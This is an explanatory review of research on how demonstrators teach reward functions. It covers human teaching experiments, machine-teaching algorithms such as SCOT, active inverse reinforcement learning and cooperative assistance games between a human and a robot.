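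The first experiment used a small grid with three possible goals, and 59 of the 60 recruits provided usable data. The Do group earned money for each correct goal they reached, while the Show group's bonus depended on how well a partner who did not know the goal would do after seeing their moves. To reach one of the goals, a person could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first looked like heading for another goal in the lower right corner, so going up first made the intended goal clearer.

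Participants had three attempts at each of the two goals where the model predicted a difference. On average, the Show group took the clearer route on 1.82 of the three attempts, and the Do group on 1.05. The Show group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, averaging 0.83 trials with a swerve, compared with 0.26 for the Do group. The model had not predicted this, and Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying to signal that they were heading straight for a goal on the diagonal. Arriving at a goal already identifies it, so the clearer route only lets an observer know sooner.

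The second experiment used the grid of coloured tiles, where the demonstrator's behaviour has to convey which of three colours are safe. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people and excluded two for missing data, leaving 58. Everyone first practised on all eight reward functions. They learned from feedback which colours cost points, then used this to cross a new grid. In the main part, the experimenters told everyone which colours were safe. The Do group just crossed the grid for points. The Show group also earned points, but knew that someone would watch their moves and then have to cross a different grid.

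The Do group took efficient routes, while the Show group wandered much like the pedagogic teacher in the model. After reaching their first coloured tile, the Show group spent 87 per cent of their moves on coloured tiles, compared with 82 per cent for the Do group. The clearest difference was that the Show group returned to places they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the Do group. The two groups won about the same number of points, with no detectable difference.

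That last result is little evidence of whether people would give up reward to teach. One reviewer of a draft by Ho and colleagues noted that a long path over safe tiles earns exactly as much as a short one, because extra steps carried no penalty. The Show group could therefore loop without earning less.

Another reviewer asked whether people in the Show group were just acting more randomly, which would also make them revisit tiles. In the published version, Ho and colleagues allowed for this by fitting an ordinary planner with adjustable randomness. The pedagogic model still described the Show group better, while the ordinary planner described the Do group better.

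The researchers then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which searches for the reward function that makes the observed moves most probable. They did not build in the fact that each colour was worth either 0 or −2, so this literal learner had to estimate a number for each. Its estimates were still closer to the true rewards when it learned from the Show group. The same was true of demonstrations generated from the researchers' two models. The article shows the gap in a chart but gives no statistical test of it, so the experiment supports the claim that teaching helps a literal learner but does not give a precise estimate of how much. Milli and Dragan later used these demonstrations to compare literal and pragmatic learners.

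### What demonstrators expect an observer to infer

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account, in which a demonstrator chooses actions for their effects on both the world and an observer's beliefs. For example, someone who teaches a child to tie shoelaces wants the laces tied and also wants the child to learn how. The demonstrator predicts what the observer will believe by assuming that the observer reads each action as an attempt to get something done.

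The paper first returned to the coloured tiles, analysing 58 participants under the same design as before, so this part should not count as an independent replication. Its new analysis fitted the account to each person separately. Adding a wish to change the observer's beliefs clearly improved the fit for the Show group, but not detectably for the Do group.

Ho and colleagues then replaced the algorithm with human observers, who watched all 464 demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high for the Show group's demonstrations as for the Do group's. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 1.14. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, an earlier conference paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues, had reported the same pattern, with gains both from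 the demonstrator's intention to show and from the observer's belief that the demonstrator had that intention.

We can't learn much from the coloured-tile experiment about what demonstrators think goes on in an observer's head. Someone who steps on orange tiles to show that they are safe might expect the observer to reason about intentions, or might just be displaying the evidence. A second experiment in the 2020 paper separated these possibilities, using a game in which teaching could lower the demonstrator's score. Players lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green tiles could make a player jump over the next tile. On some rounds they were strong and worked three times in four, and on others they were weak and worked one time in four.

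The 41 people in the Show group had to show a partner which kind they had, and won or lost 50 points depending on whether the partner answered correctly. Another 39 people just played.

Suppose a green tile is next to a red one, and the player tries to jump over the red tile. The expected loss is 2.5 points if the green tile is strong and 7.5 if it is weak, so a sensible player is much more likely to try the jump with a strong tile. The attempt is therefore evidence that the tile is strong, even if the jump fails. After one failure, an observer who only counts successes and failures would lower the probability of "strong" from one half to one quarter. An observer who also thinks the player is nine times as likely to try the jump with a strong tile would raise that probability to three quarters.

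Ho and colleagues compared two simulated demonstrators. The first expected the observer to reason about intentions, and the second expected the observer only to count outcomes. Both jumped more often than a player who was not teaching, but only the first took more risky jumps.

People in the Show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the others, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. They could reasonably accept the risk, because a risky jump from a strong tile is worth taking if it raises the partner's chance of answering correctly by more than 2.5 percentage points, leaving aside any steps it saves. Their greater use of risky jumps is good evidence that demonstrators count on observers to work out what they were trying to do. However, the groups differed less clearly than on the coloured tiles. The account with communicative goals also fitted players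 who weren't teaching somewhat better than ordinary planning did, though the improvement was far larger for the Show group.

Another 320 people watched these rounds and guessed whether the tiles were strong or weak. Their odds of being right were more than twice as high when the demonstrator had been teaching. Telling them that the demonstrator was trying to teach made no detectable difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could add little because observers had only two answers to choose from and the teaching demonstrations were already so effective.

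Knowing that someone is teaching can matter much more in experiments with children. Ho and colleagues applied their account to a study by Butler and Markman, in which an adult put a wooden block on some paperclips and the clips stuck to it. The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds explored these longer, and tried harder to pick up clips with them, if the adult had first told them to watch. Three-year-olds showed no such difference.

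Infants also seem to draw conclusions about an adult's choice of method. Király and colleagues had an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. When she first called for the infants' attention, more of them copied the head movement if her hands were free than if she was using them to hold a blanket. When she did not address them, there was no detectable difference. In Ho and colleagues' account, a demonstrator with free hands who wants to be understood must have had a reason to use her head.

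These experiments don't show how closely a teacher follows what a particular learner believes. The demonstrators in both tasks taught strangers they could not see, and nobody told them what the observer had concluded so far. They needed only a general idea of how a newcomer interprets actions. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in the conference paper that their model also assumes the demonstrator knows exactly how each action will change the observer's beliefs. A real teacher rarely knows this and may misjudge what the learner already thinks. The teachers in Khan and colleagues' study had no way to notice such a mistake, because the robot followed people with its gaze but never learned anything.

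## How many demonstrations does it take to teach a reward function?

The coloured tiles allowed only eight reward functions, but in most work on IRL a colour can be worth any amount. There are then infinitely many possible reward functions, and no number of demonstrations will single out one of them. A teacher can still ensure that the learner acts correctly, and two algorithms calculate which demonstrations will do this.

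### What a demonstration rules out

Brown and Niekum's *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell is the goal, where the task ends. The top middle cell is grey and the others are white. The reward function is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature of a cell by a weight and adds the results. The only features are the two colours, so a white cell has reward w and the grey cell has reward g.

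The teacher avoids the grey cell. From the top right corner the teacher goes down, along the bottom row and up to the goal, although the way straight across is two steps shorter. A discount factor of 0.9 makes each reward count for 90 per cent as much as it would have one step earlier. The long way is at least as good as the short way only if

w + 0.9w + 0.81w + 0.729w + 0.6561w ≥ w + 0.9g + 0.81w

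which simplifies to 2.539w ≥ g. If a white cell is worth −1, the grey cell must be worth −2.539 or less.

On a chart with w on one axis and g on the other, this inequality draws a straight line through the origin and keeps everything on one side of it, which is a half-space. Each action the teacher takes gives one such inequality for every alternative the teacher passed over:

weights · (features expected after the chosen action − features expected after the alternative) ≥ 0

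The dot means the learner multiplies each weight by the amount of its feature and adds the products. Both sets of expected features are discounted totals, calculated as if the teacher's policy is followed from the next step on.

The half-spaces from all the states intersect in the policy's behavioural equivalence class, the set of reward functions that make the policy optimal. In the grid, this class contains all weights with w ≤ 0 and g ≤ 2.539w. The first condition holds because a teacher who gained from white cells would put off reaching the goal. Demonstrations of the policy in this grid can't narrow the weights down further, because a teacher with weights of −1 and −3 acts exactly like one with −2 and −6, or one with −1 and −50. So a learner that picks the wrong pair from the class still acts correctly here.

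How much of this the learner finds out depends on where the demonstration starts. The table's last column gives the share of all weights between −1 and 1 that remain possible.

| Starting cell | Value of the grey cell, if white is −1 | Weights still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | anything | 50% |
| Top middle (grey) | −0.1 or less | 24% |
| Bottom middle or bottom right | −1 or less | 12.5% |
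| Top right | −2.539 or less | 5% |

Only the demonstration from the top right determines the whole class. A learner that has only seen the teacher start in the bottom row might conclude that both colours are worth −1 and then walk straight across from the top right. If the grey cell is really worth −5, that route earns −6.3 points and the detour earns −4.1, so the policy loss from that corner is 2.2.

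A literal teacher does the task from wherever they happen to be. If they are equally likely to start in any of the five cells outside the goal, they would need five demonstrations on average to get one that starts in the top right. A pedagogic teacher needs only one, because they choose to start there.

The same constraints can help a machine teach people. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggested this use, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) applies it to robots. For example, a constraint might concern how much further a robot vacuum cleaner will travel to keep away from furniture.

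### Shrinking the space of weights

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, built a teacher that tries to rule out as many candidate reward weights as it can. It first works out the best policy from the true weights. To estimate the volume of weights still possible, it samples random points in the weight space and counts how many satisfy every half-space constraint from the demonstrations so far. It then picks the starting cell whose demonstration would reduce this count the most. If several routes from that cell are equally good, it samples some and keeps the most informative. It repeats this process until the volume falls below a threshold.

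Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on two small maps with three features. On the first map, two routes led to a single target. When light and dark ground had the same reward, the algorithm chose one demonstration, starting where the routes were equally long. When dark ground had a lower reward, it moved the start to the point where the longer, lighter route was only just worth taking. The second map had two targets, and one demonstration was not enough because the learner might think the teacher was avoiding the other target. The algorithm chose starting points near the place where the teacher would switch from one target to the other.

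When the same learner instead received demonstrations of the same policy from random starting cells, it needed about 16 times as many to do equally well on the first map and about eight times as many on the second. Both teachers acted perfectly, so the whole gain came from the choice of starting cells. Cakmak and Lopes also turned this idea into advice for human teachers.

However, a small volume does not guarantee a small policy loss. In the six-cell grid, a threshold of 15 per cent would let the teacher stop after a demonstration from the bottom row, when the learner could still walk through the grey cell. With a threshold of 4 per cent, the teacher would never stop, because 5 per cent of the weights fit the policy perfectly. The right threshold differs from task to task, and the teacher has no simple way to find it.

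### Covering every constraint

Brown and Niekum's alternative, set cover optimal teaching (SCOT), doesn't measure volume. It lists the half-spaces that bound the behavioural equivalence class and looks for demonstrations that between them reveal every one:

1. Work out the best policy under the true weights, and the features to expect after every action in every state.
2. Write down the half-space for each comparison between a best action and an alternative.
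3. Remove the redundant half-spaces. To test one, the algorithm leaves it out and checks whether any weights could then break it while satisfying the rest. If none could, it adds nothing.
4. Generate demonstrations from each possible starting cell and note which of the remaining half-spaces each reveals.
5. Pick the demonstration that reveals the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

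In the six-cell grid, two half-spaces survive the third step. The demonstration from the top right reveals both, so SCOT picks it and stops.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids in which each cell had one of eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, meaning one cell and the move the teacher makes there. After the learner estimated the reward function, Brown and Niekum counted the cells where its policy took a wrong action.

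| Method | Pairs | Wrong actions | Policy loss | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 |
| Volume method, 1 million points | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1.076 | 1,621 |
| Volume method, 10 million points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 |
| SCOT, redundant half-spaces kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 |

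The volume method's sets are smaller because it stops too early. In this experiment it had no threshold and stopped when no new demonstration reduced its volume estimate. With eight weights, the remaining region can be a tiny part of the space. If it fills one part in a hundred million, ten million random points will probably all miss it, so the estimate will be zero and the algorithm will stop. Using more points makes the method slower but delays this, so the sets grow and the errors fall.

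Ties cause the same mistake. Suppose two moves from one cell are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both. The learner then knows that their values are equal, which confines the weights to a flat slice of the space. A flat slice has no volume, so the estimate drops to zero even though infinitely many weights remain. Brown and Niekum give an example in which the algorithm stops without demonstrating anything from one of the corners, so the learner doesn't know what to do there.

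The last row of the table is the most important for comparing SCOT with a literal teacher. With almost the same number of pairs, random choice left about 15 times as many wrong actions as SCOT. Most of these mistakes had little effect on performance, though, since the policy loss was only 0.015. The experiment doesn't show how many random pairs would have matched SCOT's accuracy, so it measures the gain in accuracy but not the gain in speed.

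### Is SCOT's set the smallest?

Brown and Niekum claim that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest teaching set. Taken literally, this means SCOT can teach with about 63 per cent of the minimum, which is impossible. More charitably, it means SCOT never needs more than 1/0.63, or about 1.58, times the minimum, but that bound doesn't follow from the set cover problem either.

Suppose there are 30 half-spaces, and two demonstrations reveal 15 each with no overlap. A third demonstration reveals 16, eight from each group, and SCOT picks it first because it reveals the most. Seven half-spaces are then still missing from each group. If three other demonstrations reveal four, two and one of these from each group, SCOT picks them in that order and ends up with four demonstrations when two would have been enough. The standard guarantee for this greedy method is that it needs at most 1 +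 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times the minimum, where n is the number of items to cover. For 30 half-spaces, the limit is about four times the minimum. The proof doesn't rule out overlaps like the one in this example, though they may never occur in a real grid.

The 63 per cent figure applies to a different problem, in which the teacher may give only a fixed number of demonstrations. The greedy method then reveals at least 63 per cent as many half-spaces as the best choice of that many demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes claim the same figure for the uncertainty their teacher removes, and this is correct if the teacher can measure the volumes accurately.

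The error doesn't affect what the learner learns, because SCOT continues until it has covered everything. But it means 17.2 pairs is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set for those grids.

### Learners that ask for demonstrations

SCOT needs the true weights, so its practical use is as a benchmark for teachers and learners that don't have them. Brown and Niekum used it to evaluate active learners, which choose a starting cell and then see the teacher act from there for 20 steps.

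One experiment compared three ways of choosing demonstrations with choosing them at random, on 100 random 10 × 10 grids with ten features. The first learner asked about the cell where it was least sure of the right action. The second looked for the demonstration it expected to change its beliefs the most. The third asked about the cell where its current plan might lose the most value, judged by the 95th percentile of the loss across the reward functions it still considered possible.

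All of them did about equally well at first. After more queries, the learner that asked where it was least sure which action to take did no better than random choice, while the other two did better. The learner that asked about possible losses came close to SCOT. The gap was larger in the row of 1,000 points, where a teacher needed two examples and an active learner needed ten. It may be smaller on the grids partly because a 20-step demonstration reveals a good deal wherever it starts. A learner that asks good questions may therefore gain most of what a fully informed teacher could offer, at least on grids like these. But SCOT's sequence is not proven to be the best, so the gap between such a learner and the best possible teacher could be larger than it looks.

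SCOT and the volume method choose all the demonstrations in advance. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies teachers who choose each demonstration based on the learner's progress. This matters most when the teacher is unsure of the learner's algorithm. Brown and Niekum also changed the learner, with BIO-IRL, a method that assumes demonstrations are informative.

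### What zero policy loss depends on

Brown and Niekum prove that a learner loses nothing if its weights belong to the behavioural equivalence class and don't make every cell equally valuable, but their proof doesn't account for ties. In the six-cell grid, weights of 0 for white and −1 for grey satisfy both conditions, yet a learner with these weights isn't penalised for wandering over white cells and has no reason to head for the goal. Such weights lie on the edge of the class; a learner with weights strictly inside it loses nothing.

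The demonstrations also have to be free of errors if the learner treats every action as the best one. Suppose the teacher in the top right corner mistakenly walks through the grey cell. This learner will conclude that g ≥ 2.539w and permanently rule out the true weights. A learner that assumes noisily rational choice will only lower the probability of the true weights, and later demonstrations can raise it again.

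Occasional mistakes can help the learner if it knows how often to expect them. With β = 1 and true weights of −1 and −5, the teacher would take the long way from the top right about nine times as often as the short way. If the grey cell were worth −50, the teacher would almost never take the short way. A learner that sees enough attempts can therefore tell −5 from −50, which it could not do from perfect demonstrations in this grid.

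Assuming that the reward is linear in the features is less restrictive than it sounds, because a feature can be any function of the situation. But the teacher and learner must use the same features. If the teacher cares about noise and the learner only records colour, the learner will attribute the teacher's choice of quiet routes to their colour, and more demonstrations will not correct this.

### Rewards that carry over to new environments

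The guarantee covers only the environment in which the teacher demonstrated. A learner that infers a value of −50 for the grey cell, when the true value is −3, still acts perfectly in the six-cell grid. In a larger grid, where avoiding a grey cell means crossing ten extra white ones, it takes the detour and loses 10 points to avoid losing 3, ignoring the discount. If it inferred −3 when the true value was −50, it would cross the grey cell and lose 50 points to avoid losing 10. A demonstration in the larger grid would distinguish the two values, because a teacher who crosses the grey cell there shows that it is less bad than the detour.

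*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited, error-free feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. If the routes there never differ in a certain combination of features, the learner can add any amount of that combination to the weights without changing which routes it prefers. In another environment where routes do differ in that combination, adding enough of it reverses a preference. In the simplest case, the first environment is a grid with no grey cells, so no feedback there can reveal what grey is worth.

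They also generated 200 random layouts of a six-cell grid and worked out what perfect demonstrations would reveal about the weights in each. The demonstrations determined the weights almost completely in some layouts but left a wide range of possible weights in others, typically those with more grey cells.

Their algorithm, hierarchical SCOT, first picks environments that can reveal half-spaces the others can't, and then picks the feedback to give within them. In one test, 50 small grids shared a reward function but differed in layout. Ten were held out of the teaching, and the learner had no policy loss on them. On a second set of grids, with lava to avoid, the loss was close to zero. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to a clearly higher loss on both sets. When teaching with demonstrations, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 environments on the plain grids and 5.5 on the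 lava grids.

In some runs the teacher compared two routes, corrected a route, or stopped the learner partway through instead of giving a demonstration. In the grid where Larian and colleagues compared all four kinds of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible weights most for every budget up to 20 items, because one demonstration sets the teacher's choice against the alternatives at every step, while a comparison gives only a single half-space. With unlimited feedback, comparisons reveal more than demonstrations, since the teacher can also rank two bad routes that a good demonstrator would never take. The learner could ask whether crossing the grey cell is worse than taking several extra steps on white ones, and so find out how bad grey is without leaving the six-cell grid. Emergency stops did worst. On the lava grids, a map of the results for stops alone still showed an average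 loss of 0.188, while the maps for the other three kinds of feedback showed no loss.

A learner that doesn't know the reward function can also choose the environments in which it watches the expert. When Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) tested this in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner needed fewer demonstrations than with random environments, and the rewards it learned carried over better. They did not prove how many demonstrations it would need.

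*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer for experts who choose noisily rationally, with a reliability the learner knows. The learner first watches the expert once in each available environment, then keeps choosing the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward function it knows least. After the first pass, its worst loss across those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside this set, some loss may remain however many demonstrations the learner sees, because parts of the reward function that matter there may never have affected the expert's behaviour.

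In a test with 100 random mazes, a version of the learner that skipped the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what a learner that cycled through the mazes achieved with 100. The version without the warm-up often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach a goal moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally valuable. The version with the warm-up, which is the one the proof covers, caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

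The benefit of choosing environments actively depends on how much they differ. When they all revealed the same things, choosing among them did not help. Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. When the training environments were about equally different from one another, active choice cut the worst loss by only 9 per cent compared with cycling through them. When some were similar and others unusual, it cut the loss by about a third. In both cases, a learner that had watched the expert in only one environment did much worse.

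These results come from small problems. On a 6 × 6 grid, SCOT worked with more features than the volume method, which chose too few demonstrations once there were ten or more features. In continuous spaces, SCOT can only approximate the behavioural equivalence class by sampling starting points, so it may miss a half-space that matters. The 2022 work on environment design went furthest, testing continuous mazes and simulated robots. Larian and colleagues leave continuous problems and noisy human feedback to future work. Villin and colleagues tested only small environments with finitely many states, and suggest that a neural network could supply the features for larger ones.

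## Does sharing a goal with the learner lead a demonstrator to teach?

The pedagogic teachers described so far all had a reason to teach that was separate from the task. SCOT was designed to choose demonstrations, Ho and colleagues paid their Show group for what a partner learned, and Milli and Dragan's teacher gets a bonus when the learner's belief improves. Someone who works alongside a robot usually just wants the work done. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that wanting the work done can be reason enough to teach, because a robot that knows what the person wants can do more of it.

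### The rules of an assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world. It consists of:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible reward parameters, written θ, which describe what the human wants
- a reward function R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ), which both players share
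- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less

Before play begins, chance picks a starting state and a value of θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step the players see the state and each other's actions. The same reward counts for both, but the robot has to work out θ from what the human does. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

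R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The robot's aim is always to get the human what the human wants. If it learns from someone's mornings that they like coffee, it should bring them coffee, not want coffee itself.

The human can have a reason to teach even though the reward includes no term for teaching or learning. Later rewards depend on what the robot does, which depends on what it believes about θ, and the human's actions now affect that belief. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus any increase in later reward from what the robot learns by seeing it. Efficient learning, which is the objective in machine teaching, is here a by-product of maximising reward, so the human has no reason to teach anything that would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged.

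A shared goal can lead the human to teach only if the human is modelled as a player. Fern and colleagues had already studied robots that help a human whose goal is hidden from them, but they modelled the human as part of the robot's surroundings. The human followed a fixed rule and so could not respond to what the robot didn't know.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved with a small example that even a literal learner can do better with a teacher who isn't literal. In the example, a human acts once, and a robot watches and then acts once. They make office supplies, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. At θ = 1 the human cares only about paperclips, and at θ = 0 only about staples. The robot starts out considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

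The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the robot knew θ, it would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, because that would be worth 50, which is more than 90θ for paperclips alone or 90(1 − θ) for staples alone.

A literal teacher makes whatever is worth most on their own turn, which is two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. One of each is always worth 1, so it ties with the best option only when θ is exactly 1/2.

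A literal learner reasons backwards from this. After two paperclips, it concludes that θ is somewhere between 1/2 and 1. As in Ramachandran and Amir's result, its best plan is to act on the average, which is 3/4, so it makes 90 paperclips. After two staples, it makes 90 staples. After one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each. (A learner that assumed noisily rational choice would interpret one of each in the same way, since that choice is as likely at θ as at 1 − θ.)

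The human can now add up what each choice leads to:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Making one of each is best when its total reward, 51, is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is true for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554). At θ = 0.49, a literal teacher makes two staples for a reward of 1.02, and the robot adds 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. A teacher who makes one of each gives up 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot's output is then worth 50, for a total of 51. The teacher makes this choice because it earns more reward, without any separate aim to teach.

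The whole gain comes from the human's teaching, and the robot doesn't need to change how it responds. If it knew the human was teaching, it would infer from two paperclips that θ averages 0.78 instead of 0.75, and would still make 90 paperclips. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

The gain is small, however. It peaks at θ = 1/2, where the total rises from 46 to 51, and falls to zero at both ends of the range. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds 25/92, or about 0.27, to a total of 69. Even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average by only 0.28.

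Teaching helps here only when θ is near the point where the robot would otherwise choose wrongly. At θ = 1, the robot's estimate of 3/4 is far from the true value, but it still makes 90 paperclips, and a better estimate would not improve the result. If θ always fell in the range where teaching helps, the average gain would be 2.5 on a total of 48.5, or about 5 per cent. The theorem establishes only that there are games where teaching helps, so the size of the gain has to be worked out for each task.

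### Visiting the second-best place

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues next tried a navigation task that was too large to solve exhaustively. The human steers a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random cell and steers itself. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each strongest at a particular point and fading with distance, so the map has areas of high and low reward.

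The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, a method that treats better paths as more likely and looks for weights that would explain the features along the path it saw. To teach this robot, the researchers' algorithm works out what features the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true weights. It then picks the path that maximises

reward along the path − η × (distance between the path's features and the expected features)²

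where η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be understood. The robot expects people to take various paths, so the average includes some time at lesser peaks. A single path that matches the average has to visit them too. In the researchers' illustration, the literal teacher goes straight to the highest peak and stays there, and the robot learns where that peak is but little else. The instructive teacher visits both of the high areas, and the robot infers a map much closer to the true one.

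The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights, with either three or ten features. The instructive demonstrations led to lower policy loss, inferred rewards closer to the true ones, and behaviour closer to what the true rewards imply. The F statistic was above 962 in every comparison, so chance is an implausible explanation, but this statistic doesn't measure the size of the improvement. On the last two measures, the gap was wider with three features than with ten, perhaps because one path can cover three features more easily.

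The researchers also varied how rational the robot expected its teacher to be, and policy loss was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between reward functions that share a best path, as in the six-cell grid. A robot that expects good but imperfect choices can also learn from the path which places are second best.

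Both teachers were programs, and the instructive one knew the robot's algorithm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nonetheless predicted that experienced users of such systems would start to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly instead of ones that earn immediate reward.

### Cooking with a robot that expects to be taught

In the navigation task the robot kept reading its teacher literally. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let both sides adjust, using the same kind of fixed point that Shafto and colleagues had proposed for teachers and learners. Their human is noisily rational:

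P(action | θ, robot's belief) ∝ exp(β × value to the team)

An action's value to the team depends partly on what the robot will do after the action changes its belief. The robot uses this formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so it interprets each action as the choice of someone who is thinking about how the robot will interpret it. The values and the belief changes depend on each other and have to be solved together, which Fisac and colleagues did by working backwards from the end of the game. Unlike the teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model, this human does not value the robot's belief for its own sake.

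The test was a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast but no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. The human has a recipe in mind and cannot name it, and the team is rewarded only if that recipe gets cooked. In one example the robot starts out believing in the wrong recipe. A literal human fails to correct it, while a pedagogic human paired with a pragmatic robot succeeds. With four possible recipes, the teams cooked the right one this often:

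| Simulated human | Literal human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 23.5% | 29.2% |
| Noisy (β = 2.5) | 37.8% | 70.3% |
| Fairly rational (β = 5) | 45.6% | 97.3% |
| Perfectly rational | 70.8% | 100% |

The gain depends heavily on how reliably the human chooses. At β = 1, the human often fails to send the intended signal, and the robot's inference accounts for this, so it can't conclude much from any signal. At β = 5, the human usually sends the intended signal. The gain is smaller with a perfectly rational human than with a fairly rational one because the literal team already succeeds more often.

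These effects are much larger than in the paperclip game, but they are not the effect of teaching alone, because the two columns differ both in whether the human teaches and in whether the robot expects it. The table leaves out the mixed pairs (a pedagogic human with a literal robot, and a literal human with a pragmatic robot), so we can't tell from it how much each change contributes. The humans are also simulated, and they behave exactly as the pragmatic robot assumes.

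The solution may not be unique either. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who uses a blue button and a red button to tell a robot whether to fetch a blue or a red object. If the person and the robot both expect the blue button to mean the red object, that convention works as well as matching the colors. People tend to match the colors, but nothing in the mathematics requires a robot to do so.

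### Larger games, and what the human does in them

Solving these games was very slow at first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that a coordinator could in principle solve any assistance game for both players by choosing the robot's action and a rule that sets the human's action for each possible θ. The number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. With three ingredients, each player has four options, counting doing nothing. If there are four possible recipes, the human has 4⁴ = 256 rules, and pairing each with the robot's four options gives 1,024 combinations to consider at every step.

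Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the search over rules is unnecessary. The algorithm plans backwards from the end, so when it reaches a given step it already has the robot's planned response to everything the human might do. The human knows θ. For each θ, the algorithm can therefore calculate what every human action would be worth and keep only the best one. In the example above, this leaves the robot's four actions to search over. The result is still optimal, and exact solutions became far quicker to find in a game with two ingredients:

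| Possible recipes | Earlier method | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The same calculation works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the chance of each action depends on its value. Malik and colleagues also used the idea in approximate planners and solved one game with about ten billion states.

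In one game they solved, a sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with the meat. A literal human who wants soup may start with any ingredient, and one who wants a sandwich may start with meat or bread, so the robot can remain unsure which meal the human wants. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup makes tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. When the human does nothing, the robot infers that they want a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have made tomatoes.

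The pause, which Malik and colleagues call pure signalling, shows that teaching can appear in a solution when nobody has asked for it. Other signals can also work. Suppose the game lasts two rounds, so the players can make four portions between them. A human who wanted a sandwich could make bread instead of pausing. Even a literal robot would then think a sandwich 60 per cent likely, because a literal human makes bread half the time for a sandwich and a third of the time for soup. That is enough for the robot to add the second portion of bread. A human who wanted soup could make tomatoes, which would leave the robot certain. In this version, a teacher who understands a literal robot could succeed every time without any change in the robot.

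Malik and colleagues also ran a comparison in which only the human's behaviour changed. They trained robots on different assumptions about the human's rationality and paired them with simulated humans who either taught or did not. With four recipes, teams succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the human taught, even if the human was noisy. When the human did not teach, success fell to about 70 per cent for a rational human and 40 per cent for a noisy one. Some of that drop may have occurred because the robots expected teaching and did not get it, so the drop probably overstates how much a teacher would help a literal robot.

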